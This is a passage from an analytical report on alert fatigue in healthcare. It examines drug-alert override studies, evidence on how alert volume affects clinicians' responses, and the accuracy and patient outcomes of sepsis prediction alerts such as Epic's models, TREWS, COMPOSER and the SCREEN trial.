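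Another of the 23 studies followed patients in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital from July 2016 to April 2017, after the change of software. Clinicians overrode 88.5% of alerts of the five types studied. Two clinical pharmacists independently reviewed 2,448 overrides, and an experienced physician settled any remaining disagreements. The reviewers judged 81.6% of these overrides appropriate, based on criteria such as whether the patient had taken the drug safely before, whether it was a regular home medicine, and whether the aim was only to keep a dying patient comfortable.

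In these units, 87.5% of kidney-alert overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% among the outpatients. The difference reflects the alerts more than the doctors. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in intensive care were for electrolytes such as potassium and magnesium, and the researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant. The old system had no electrolyte alerts. Many of the other overridden alerts warned of kidney injuries that were already improving.

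Clinicians who override many alerts are often right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Some of the inappropriate overrides carried serious risks, including a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage, and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin.

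These percentages depend heavily on the criteria and the sample. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts* studied the same hospital's intensive care units in overlapping months, and its reviewers judged none of the interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 82% in the larger study. But the smaller study included only overrides for which the clinician had chosen the reason "Inaccurate warning", and only 15 of those were for interaction alerts. Its reviewers also counted an override as inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at any risk, however rare the harm. The 0% at the bottom of the review's range for interaction alerts comes from those 15 overrides.

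Reviewers tend to agree on which overrides are appropriate. In the larger intensive-care study, the two pharmacists agreed 92.1% of the time, and their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89. They applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too strict or too lenient. The pharmacists also worked from records and did not ask prescribers for their reasoning, so an override counts as appropriate even if the doctor closed an irrelevant alert without reading it.

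The reasons clinicians enter for overriding alerts don't help much in determining whether fatigue is the cause. In a study of the reason "Inaccurate warning", only 22 of 493 clinicians ever chose it, and it accounted for 1.0% of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers checked some of the overrides that gave this reason and found 66% of them appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common reasons such as "Will monitor" offered little insight into fatigue. A doctor may choose "Will monitor" because they plan to monitor the patient or because it is the quickest way to dismiss the alert.

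### Do inappropriate overrides harm patients?

The larger intensive-care study also covered adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine). Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides. Two reviewers who did not know whether an override had been appropriate then looked for the kind of harm the alert had warned about and found 56 events. The reported rates were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override.

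The exact number deserves little weight, because only four of the 56 events were definitely due to the drug. The other 52 could have had another cause, such as the illness that brought the patient into intensive care. Thirty-six of the events were a long QTc interval, a finding on a heart tracing that means a higher risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. Some other studies would not count a long QTc interval as an injury.

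The QTc result also has a circularity problem, because the pharmacists considered the patient's QTc before treatment when judging whether an override was appropriate. A patient who starts with a long interval is therefore more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to cross the limit that counts as an adverse event, whatever the new drug does. The analysis did not adjust for starting QTc. The reported confidence interval, 4.6 to 7.7, is also too narrow for 56 events. Under the standard formula, even the split of events between the two groups that gives the narrowest interval would produce one of about 3.6 to 10.

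In one case in the study, a patient with an already very long QTc was taking ritonavir, an antiviral drug, and quetiapine for agitation. A clinician overrode an alert and added trazodone. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers classed the event as possibly related to the override.

Adverse drug events after overrides seem uncommon, judging by those that reviewers can find. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier intensive-care study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts. Most overrides were appropriate and did no harm. The researchers identified seven adverse drug events, which were again more likely when the override was an error.

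None of this establishes how much harm a hospital would avoid if its doctors accepted more alerts. That requires comparing care with and without alerts, and few studies do so. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* searched for controlled studies up to the end of 2024 and included only eight. It describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patient outcomes as unproven. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, five of which assessed clinical outcomes.

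### Why can't a 90% override rate reveal fatigue?

Imagine two clinics that each get 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are relevant and call for a change. Each clinic overrides 900.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts accepted | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Irrelevant alerts accepted | 10 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Appropriate overrides, as a share of all overrides | 99% | 90% |
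| Relevant alerts overridden | 10% | 90% |

Doctors at Clinics A and B both override nine alerts in ten, but Clinic A's doctors read their alerts and make good decisions, while Clinic B's accept one in ten regardless of whether it is relevant. Reviewers who looked only at overrides would find 90% of Clinic B's overrides appropriate and might be reassured.

When most alerts are irrelevant, most overrides will be appropriate even if clinicians don't read the alerts. The share of relevant alerts that clinicians override is more useful, but calculating it requires reviewing accepted alerts too. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed 200 overridden alerts and 182 others from an emergency department. Only 7.3% were relevant, probably partly because the researchers deliberately chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

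The two studies of overrides described above can be used to estimate the minimum share of relevant alerts that clinicians override. If the reported rates applied to all of 1,000 intensive-care alerts, clinicians would override 885, about 163 of them inappropriately, and accept 115. Even if every accepted alert was relevant, they would have overridden 163 of 278 relevant alerts, so the share is at least 59%. The same calculation for the outpatients gives at least 34%. By this measure the intensive-care staff did worse, although reviewers approved of far more of their overrides. The comparison is rough because both studies reviewed only a selection of alerts.

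Fatigue is a decline over time, so a single month's figures cannot show it, even at Clinic B. Doctors there may have responded this way since the software arrived, perhaps because the alerts are badly worded or because nobody explained them.

### Do clinicians respond less when they get more alerts?

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations against each other. One is cognitive overload, in which people have too much information and too little time or attention to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to an alert because they have seen it before. Removing uninformative alerts should help with overload, while changing the look of an old alert might help with desensitisation.

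The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts about interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year.

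Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional one they received per visit. About a quarter of reminders were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, and the acceptance rate was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The rate did not vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year.

That last result is weaker evidence against workload as a cause than it seems. Annual visit totals can't distinguish a calm full-time job from a frantic part-time one, and the records contained nothing about interruptions or time pressure. The chemical plant experiments, run in a laboratory, found that people started ignoring alarms when they had an extra task to do at the same moment, which a yearly count of visits would not show.

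The evidence against desensitisation is thin too. Only six new reminders ran long enough and reached enough clinicians to follow over time. Acceptance of one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, peaked early and then fell. Ancker and colleagues think this was because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of the other five showed no steady decline. However, these clinicians were already getting thousands of reminders a year, so they may have been tired of reminders before the new ones appeared.

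Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left almost no room to measure a decline. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9%, over four times the share that doctors accepted. Once a clinician had overridden a drug alert, the chance of overriding a repeat for the same patient was 99.9%. Such repeats also inflate a hospital's override rate, because the log counts one decision several times.

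Other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite have mixed results. In one, doctors responded to about 50% of alerts inviting them to recruit patients for a clinical trial at first, but only about 35% after 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation. In a study of warfarin, a blood thinner, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts arriving at the same time. A randomised trial of public health messages found that each extra message a week lowered the odds of remembering the content by 41%. Randomisation makes this better evidence of cause and effect, but remembering an email is very different from responding to a drug alert.

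Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, distinguished the other alerts a doctor sees during the same visit from all the alerts the doctor has seen recently. Ancker and colleagues' averages had combined the two. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues followed one depression alert, not a medication alert, at the University of California, Los Angeles. When a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression, a passive message offered the doctor a list of actions, such as adding a diagnosis or noting that treatment had begun. Choosing any of them counted as a response.

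The study covered 55,649 visits to 418 physicians over about three and a half years. After adjustment for differences between doctors and between patients, the response rates were:

| Alerts the doctor saw in the previous 90 days | Response rate |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125 to 333 | 42% |
| 334 to 720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

Alerts during the same visit had a smaller effect. The response rate fell from 35% with no competing alerts to 30% with three or more. The drop appeared only among doctors with a moderate number of recent alerts. Murad and colleagues suggest that doctors with few recent alerts can cope with several at once, and that the response rate of those with the most is already about as low as it will go.

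The timing supports a fatigue explanation. For well over a year, doctors responded to 50–60% of the depression alerts. In June 2019 the average number of competing alerts per visit doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2. Responses then fell over many months, starting before both a major software upgrade and the Covid-19 pandemic.

But the researchers did not list the date among the factors they adjusted for. Doctors' counts of recent alerts rose over time, and they also grew more used to the depression alert itself, so the analysis cannot fully separate the effect of total alert exposure from the effect of getting used to this one. The study also counted doctors as not responding if they treated the depression without clicking on anything. Psychiatrists had an adjusted response rate of 8%, compared with 35% for internists, probably because they didn't need the prompt rather than because they were neglecting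 depression.

In both studies, more alerts were associated with fewer responses. The results seem to differ on how much competing alerts in the same visit matter, but Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians by their average number of reminders per visit. Clinicians with a high average have also seen many reminders over the past few months, so the 30% figure may combine the effects of competing alerts and past exposure.

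### What would each explanation look like in hospital logs?

Besides overload and desensitisation, clinicians may override an alert because it has been wrong before, or because they reasonably judge that it does not apply to the patient. Each explanation should leave different evidence, but that evidence could also fit a more harmless or more worrying explanation.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | What else could produce it |
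|---|---|---|
| Overload | Responses fall when several alerts arrive together or the clinician is busy, and recover when things are quieter. Relevant alerts suffer too. | Sicker patients set off more alerts about problems that their doctors are already managing. |
| Desensitisation | Responses to an alert fall the longer a clinician has been seeing it. A new or redesigned alert does better at first. | Doctors deal with the easy cases first, or the same patients set off the alert again. |
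| Distrust | Responses are low for one alert with a poor record, on busy and quiet days alike, while other alerts do better. | The alert really is irrelevant most of the time. |
| Sensible dismissal | Clinicians override irrelevant alerts and accept relevant ones, however many they receive. | Almost all alerts are irrelevant, so careless overrides also look appropriate. |

Ray and colleagues propose checking for fatigue by comparing override rates across types of alert. Fatigued clinicians should override all types at similar rates, because they are no longer paying attention to what each alert is about. If the rates differ a lot, clinicians are being more selective. Ray and colleagues cite outpatient data in which interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Perhaps doctors underestimated the danger of these interactions, or the alerts were unclear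 about it. If so, making the danger clearer might help more than making the alerts more specific, which could also remove some true warnings.

By this test, the intensive-care staff in Boston were not ignoring alerts in general. They overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs that older patients should not take, and reviewers usually thought those few overrides were wrong. The outpatient results are more worrying because clinicians overrode kidney and allergy alerts at almost the same rate (78.0% and 77.4%), although reviewers agreed with 12% of the kidney overrides and 92% of the allergy overrides. Inattention would produce roughly this pattern. But the same clinicians overrode only 28.6% of duplicate-drug alerts, so they were not dismissing everything.

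Overrides of repeated alerts are especially hard to interpret. *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* describes a study of more than 611,000 drug-allergy alerts at two US hospitals, where the override rate rose to about 88% over ten years and clinicians overrode repeats more often than first alerts. Desensitisation could explain this, but clinicians mainly said that the alerts were irrelevant, for instance because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, and that reason becomes more common with each safe prescription. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that overrides of alerts about painkillers and patients' genes also became more likely with each additional alert. The researchers offer the same explanation, because the software raised the alert for refills as well as new prescriptions.

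An override report looks the same whether a clinician is exhausted or distrusts the alerts. Nobody can use logs to tell distrust from sensible dismissal without also checking how good the alerts are. Interviews can help. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, one clinician found medication alerts helpful, while another often disagreed with the sepsis flag and could not recall it ever catching a new case. Newton and colleagues interviewed a doctor who said the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that nobody relied on them, "so there's no fatigue involved".

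### How could a hospital measure alert fatigue?

Researchers have mostly avoided the question of whether fatigue explains overrides. Ray and colleagues searched for systematic reviews of alerts to physicians that measured the number of alerts, their quality or how people responded to them. They found only one working definition of fatigue, though they had expected the reviews to share a standard one. That definition, by Kane-Gill and colleagues, used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue.

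Twelve of the 22 reviews reported the number of alerts, ten reported override rates and ten reported acceptance rates. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Just one review was rated high quality, and only three gave the number of patients, the number of physicians and the setting of the studies they covered.

Counting alerts measures a possible cause of fatigue, not the fatigue itself. Kane-Gill and colleagues suggested that future studies measure inappropriate overrides together with signs of desensitisation or high mental workload, for which questionnaires already exist. Building on this, Ray and colleagues propose that a hospital first establish a baseline rate at which clinicians respond appropriately to alerts, judging both acceptances and overrides in context. The hospital would then track this rate over time, controlling for other influences such as seasonal pressure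 or work unrelated to the alerts. A statistically significant and sustained fall would indicate fatigue, and its size would measure how severe the fatigue was.

Nobody has validated this measure, and Ray and colleagues call it hypothetical. They suggest testing whether such falls occur where alerts are numerous or irrelevant, and where other measures show that clinicians are overloaded, distrustful or desensitised. Newton and colleagues would add clinicians' own reports, because their interviewees' fatigue came in degrees and varied with the shift, the time of day and their mood.

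The depression alert in Los Angeles comes closest to the proposed pattern, with a long stable period followed by a lasting decline. However, Murad and colleagues counted clicks rather than appropriate responses. The data on falling acceptance of MedGuard's alerts in Taiwan have the same limitation.

A baseline is also hard to establish. Doctors who join a hospital may have already seen years of irrelevant pop-ups elsewhere, so their responses could be poor from the first day. The New York clinicians accepted so few drug alerts that no decline would have been visible, even if earlier fatigue had caused the low rate. Expert review is also slow, and a hospital would have to repeat it on new samples for as long as it wanted to track the trend.

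The proposed measure can also improve when doctors start overriding every alert. Clinic B's doctors responded appropriately to 820 of their 1,000 alerts, counting the 10 relevant ones they accepted and the 810 irrelevant ones they overrode. If they overrode everything, they would respond appropriately to 900, so their score would rise from 82% to 90% even though they would no longer catch any errors. A hospital that adopts the measure should therefore track responses to relevant alerts separately, though it may need to review hundreds of alerts to find a few dozen relevant ones.

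## What happened when hospitals switched on sepsis alerts?

Hospitals that switched on sepsis alerts had mixed results. Most alerts were false wherever researchers checked, even with newer and more accurate models. Clinicians answered nearly all alerts in some hospitals and ignored most in others. The strongest evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from a large randomised trial of a simple fixed rule. Several studies also link machine-learning models to fewer deaths, but the larger studies were not randomised. Hardly anyone measured alert fatigue, although many researchers warned about it.

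### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The learned model combined weighted facts about each patient into a risk score. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. They assumed the hospital would send an alert at a score of 6 or more, which was within Epic's recommended range.

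At that threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its PPV was 12%, so even if staff looked at each flagged patient only once, they would have to evaluate eight to find one with sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff who reassess a patient every time the score is above the threshold would need 109 evaluations to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next four hours.

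The model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.63. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, thought the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official US ones and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

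Epic's sepsis model also showed modest performance outside Michigan. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a later meta-analysis that put the model's average AUROC at 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies in the meta-analysis tested first-generation models.

Epic objected mainly to the threshold used in the Michigan study. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses on the wards because it produces fewer false positives, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of cases missed in the study. When a later study used a higher threshold and found that alerts came late, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review,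 in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, that most of its customers used a lower one. Each reply is reasonable, but with an AUROC of 0.63, a hospital could not have fixed both the false positives and the missed or late alerts by moving the threshold.

Epic also pointed to 183 patients whom the model would have flagged and clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. They made up 7% of the sepsis cases, and the researchers who had counted them saw the number as evidence that the model added little. To find them, staff would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or about 38 stays for each patient found. That could still be worthwhile if each evaluation is quick and earlier antibiotics would have helped these patients.

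The fairest comparison for Epic's model may be with the rules that hospitals used before it. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* (Healthcare IT News), the director said that in the company's own analysis the model alerted for 27% fewer patients than SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome), a short checklist that includes temperature, heart rate and breathing rate. A hospital that replaced a SIRS alert with Epic's model might therefore have had fewer alerts than before.

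The model also often scored patients as high-risk only after their doctors had become suspicious. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before septic patients had received tests or treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a success rate of 87% with all the data and 53% with only data from before a blood culture. Wong and colleagues note that antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so a doctor's decision to treat a patient could itself raise the score and trigger an alert that counted as correct but gave the doctor no new information.

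The Michigan researchers inferred a heavy burden of alert fatigue from the number of alerts and did not measure how anyone responded. However, there is some direct evidence of a problem in EHRIntelligence, which reports that the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many and that they were causing fatigue.

### The second version

Epic released its second model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with worsening organ function. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records.

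Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. The first model ran silently in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. With each set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases, the results were:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest and highest site | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
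| PPV, lowest and highest site | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second model was better at every site and every threshold, but a nurse at Michigan might not have noticed the difference. In the 2021 study, the first model flagged 18% of stays there with a PPV of 12%. The second flags about 19% with a PPV of 13%. The share of sepsis cases caught rose from 33% to 60%. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently, and sepsis was more common in the first.

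The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores if the patient's blood count is not back yet, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients were 10% of sepsis cases at one site and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases the model catches to between 42% and 54%.

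The definition of sepsis could have made the alerts look more accurate than they were. A patient counted as septic only if somebody took a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to do both for a patient whose organ trouble had another cause, the alert would count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not rise after the switch to the new model, so this probably didn't happen often. The figures also leave out patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

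Doctors still had time to act on many alerts. Among the cases the model caught, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, depending on the site. The first model had not provided such early warning at Michigan.

So far, these figures judge each hospital stay once. Wong and colleagues also judged every score separately, and counted how many flagged scores staff would have to evaluate for each one that sepsis followed:

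| When sepsis had to begin | Flagged scores per true one |
|---|---|
| Within 4 hours | 24–69 |
| Within 12 hours | 21–35 |
| At any time in the stay | 4–8 |

The 69 is for Michigan. It does not mean 69 patients, because one patient can account for dozens of flagged scores.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

Suppose a model scores two patients once an hour. One never develops sepsis but scores above the alert threshold ten times. The other develops sepsis in hour 30, after scoring above the threshold in hours 5 to 7 and 26 to 29. If we count patients, the model has produced one false alert and one true one, a PPV of 50%. Counting each prediction instead, and calling it true only when sepsis follows within eight hours, gives 13 false alerts and four true ones, a PPV of 24%.

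*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both calculations for Epic's second model at a threshold of 25. The data covered 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, and 3.3% of the stays involved sepsis.

The patient-level analysis used each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. The prediction-level analysis covered each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. At each hour, it compared the highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight.

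| | Patient level | Prediction level |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method overstates the model's performance. To choose which scores to use, an analyst has to know when sepsis began, which a nurse looking at an alert doesn't know. The method also leaves out early false alerts for patients who later become septic, like those in hours 5 to 7 of the example. Most patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alert, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. However, the method can also count against the model, because a patient without sepsis who stays for a week is a false positive if the score crosses the threshold even once.

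Whether to count by patient or by hourly check depends on what the hospital does with an alert. If staff add each flagged patient to a watchlist once, they need to know how many people on the list will develop sepsis, so counting by patient is better. If an alert sends a nurse to the bedside immediately, the nurse needs to know how likely sepsis is in the next few hours. Even then, the 24 false alerts are hourly checks, so a nurse would see fewer than 24 pop-ups if the software didn't repeat the alert every hour.

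The AUC of 0.62 is much lower than the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found when they judged individual predictions over four hours. This is probably partly because the Boston hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC differently, averaging separate values for each hour of the stay. In their data, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and high scores were also most common soon after arrival. Pooling all hours therefore raises the AUC, because the model tends to score new arrivals higher than patients on their third day. Comparing patients at the same hour removes this effect.

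The model ran silently in Boston, so no clinician saw an alert. Tuttle and colleagues say that 24 false alerts per true one would probably be unsustainable and could cause fatigue, but their data could not test how staff would react.

### Muting alerts for eight hours

Both teams simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, which would spare nurses repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low. Tuttle and colleagues found that it lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

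These results are compatible because one concerns how many alerts staff receive and the other concerns how well the remaining alerts distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that people who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, so the system is then silent during the hours when a warning would matter most.

Even with an AUC of 0.53, a patient who develops sepsis while alerts are muted has already triggered one. If sepsis begins during an eight-hour silence, it begins within eight hours of the alert that started the silence, so that alert was correct by the study's own rule. Muting removes the second and third warnings.

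How much that matters depends on what the nurse did after the first alert. A nurse who examined the patient and arranged to look again in two hours doesn't need another alert, but one who closed the pop-up without reading it will get no reminder while the patient gets worse. The simulation muted alerts for every patient automatically, whereas hospitals often mute them only after a clinician has judged one to be false. To find out whether muting is safe, researchers would have to count the patients whose treatment it delayed, which neither team could do from scores alone.

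### Did anyone respond, and did fewer patients die?

A more accurate model does not help patients unless somebody responds to it and treatment changes. Few studies go that far. Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, reviewed eight studies of models that update continuously and found mostly retrospective tests on old records. The main deployments with evidence on response or outcomes differ in several ways:

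| Deployment | Type of alert | Who received it | Evidence on fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS, five US hospitals | Learned | Doctors and other clinicians | Response rate only |
| COMPOSER, two emergency departments in San Diego | Learned | Nurses | Response rate, steady over five months |
| SCREEN, 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia | Fixed rule | The treating team | Not an outcome of the trial |
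| Children's model, two US emergency departments | Learned | Nurses | Not measured |
| Penn State hospital alert | Fixed rule | Doctors and others opening a patient's chart | Reported by trainee doctors in a survey |

#### TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS replaced a rule-based pop-up at one community hospital. The pop-up fired when a patient met two SIRS criteria and showed one sign of organ dysfunction.

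Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts. The figure for older tools was about 10%, according to *Early warnings, few false alerts* in Becker's Hospital Review. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, or about a third of all TREWS alerts. They kept evaluating alerts even though they rejected most of those they evaluated. The laboratory experiments on checking would lead us to expect this if a check is quick and usually settles whether the alert is correct.

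The main evidence on deaths comes from a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were and how they presented, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours than among the rest (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1).

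The study compared prompt and slow responses to the same system, so it doesn't measure how many people would have died without TREWS. It also doesn't establish that responding promptly saved patients. Clinicians can confirm sepsis quickly when the signs are typical, and patients with confusing symptoms may do worse regardless of the response. A team with time to answer an alert probably also has more time for the rest of the patient's care. Confounding could also hide a benefit if the sickest patients get the fastest confirmation. The researchers could adjust only for differences that appeared in the records.

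Suchi Saria, who led the research, also has a commercial interest in TREWS as the founder and chief executive of Bayesian Health, which sells it. Mirugwe nevertheless thinks a major reason TREWS did better than Epic's first model is that nurses and intensive-care doctors helped design it. That may be right, but Mirugwe acknowledges that the two also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and their support from hospitals.

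#### COMPOSER

COMPOSER, a deep neural network, labels a patient "indeterminate" instead of raising an alert when the patient's data differ too much from the cases it was trained on. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* reports that, in tests on emergency patients from another hospital, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than a simpler neural network. Its PPV was almost the same (13.4% versus 13.0%). Nurses would therefore get far fewer false alerts with COMPOSER, but each alert would be about as likely to be false.

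Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after two emergency departments in San Diego switched on a deep learning model that predicts sepsis (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). The alerts went to nurses, who open patients' charts more often than doctors do. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 each. They answered more than half of them with "Will notify MD immediately" and left only 5.9% unanswered.

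*Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the study, describes the 5.9% as the share of alerts that nurses dismissed. This understates how often nurses dismissed alerts, because they could also answer "No infection suspected", which is a dismissal with a reason. The pattern of replies stayed the same for five months, so there was no sign of growing fatigue, though any would have been surprising with fewer than two alerts a month per nurse.

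Of the 1,152 patients with sepsis who came in after the hospitals switched on COMPOSER, 9.5% died in hospital. Boussina and colleagues used earlier trends to estimate that 11.4% would have died without it. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) is equivalent to 22 fewer deaths. The death rate before the switch was 10.3%, so it fell by only 0.8 points, and more than half of the estimated benefit depends on a forecast that the rate would otherwise have risen. The death rate fell significantly at one of the two hospitals, with no significant change at the other.

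A rough calculation gives another reason for caution. The two departments received around 1,100 alerts in the five months. COMPOSER's PPV was 20% in earlier tests on emergency patients, and if that held, about 220 of the alerts were true. At the expected death rate, around 25 of those patients would have died, and the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to explain the whole fall. The real PPV may have been much higher, or the flagged patients may have been sicker than average. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the alert made staff more aware of sepsis in general, which could have helped patients who were never flagged. If none of these is true, something else must explain part of the fall.

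Antibiotics came sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor. For an 80-year-old man with typical scores, the study's model predicts 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics after that reply, and 14.5 hours after "No infection suspected". But nurses presumably called a doctor when the signs of infection were clearer, and those patients would have been treated sooner anyway. The study did not examine patients without sepsis, so it could not measure how many of them received unnecessary antibiotics.

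#### The SCREEN trial

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) tested a much simpler alert at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The alert used the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA), which checks for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

The trial had a stepped-wedge design. All 45 wards began without visible alerts, and every two months five more wards switched them on, in random order. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), explains that the software ran on every ward from the start but kept the alerts hidden until a ward's turn came. The researchers could so identify patients who would have set off an alert and see how staff treated them without one.

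HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) summarises the results for about 60,000 patients. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). Staff were more likely to test the patient's lactate and order fluids after an alert, which suggests that they were acting on it. Fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, but emergency resuscitation calls, new dialysis and infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on, became more common.

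Wards were randomly assigned dates to switch on their alerts, so this trial is better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of TREWS and COMPOSER. A weakness of the design is that more wards have alerts later in the trial. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the Covid-19 pandemic changed both the patients and their care during that time. The researchers adjusted for time, but this adjustment can fail if the pandemic hit some wards harder than others.

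SCREEN compared a fixed rule with no alert, so it does not show that fixed rules are better than learned models. It is evidence that alerts can do some good without a sophisticated model. Hospitals that already have a sepsis alert, or whose staff already look for sepsis routinely, may have less to gain.

Boussina and colleagues describe two smaller randomised trials of learned models. One included 142 patients and found fewer deaths and shorter stays. The other tested Epic's first model in a single emergency department, where alerts went to pharmacists as well as clinicians. Patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days. This benefit is surprising because the model was so inaccurate. Involving pharmacists may have got antibiotics to patients sooner, making even a mediocre warning useful, but a small trial at one site can also produce a favourable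 result by chance.

### Where alerts achieved little

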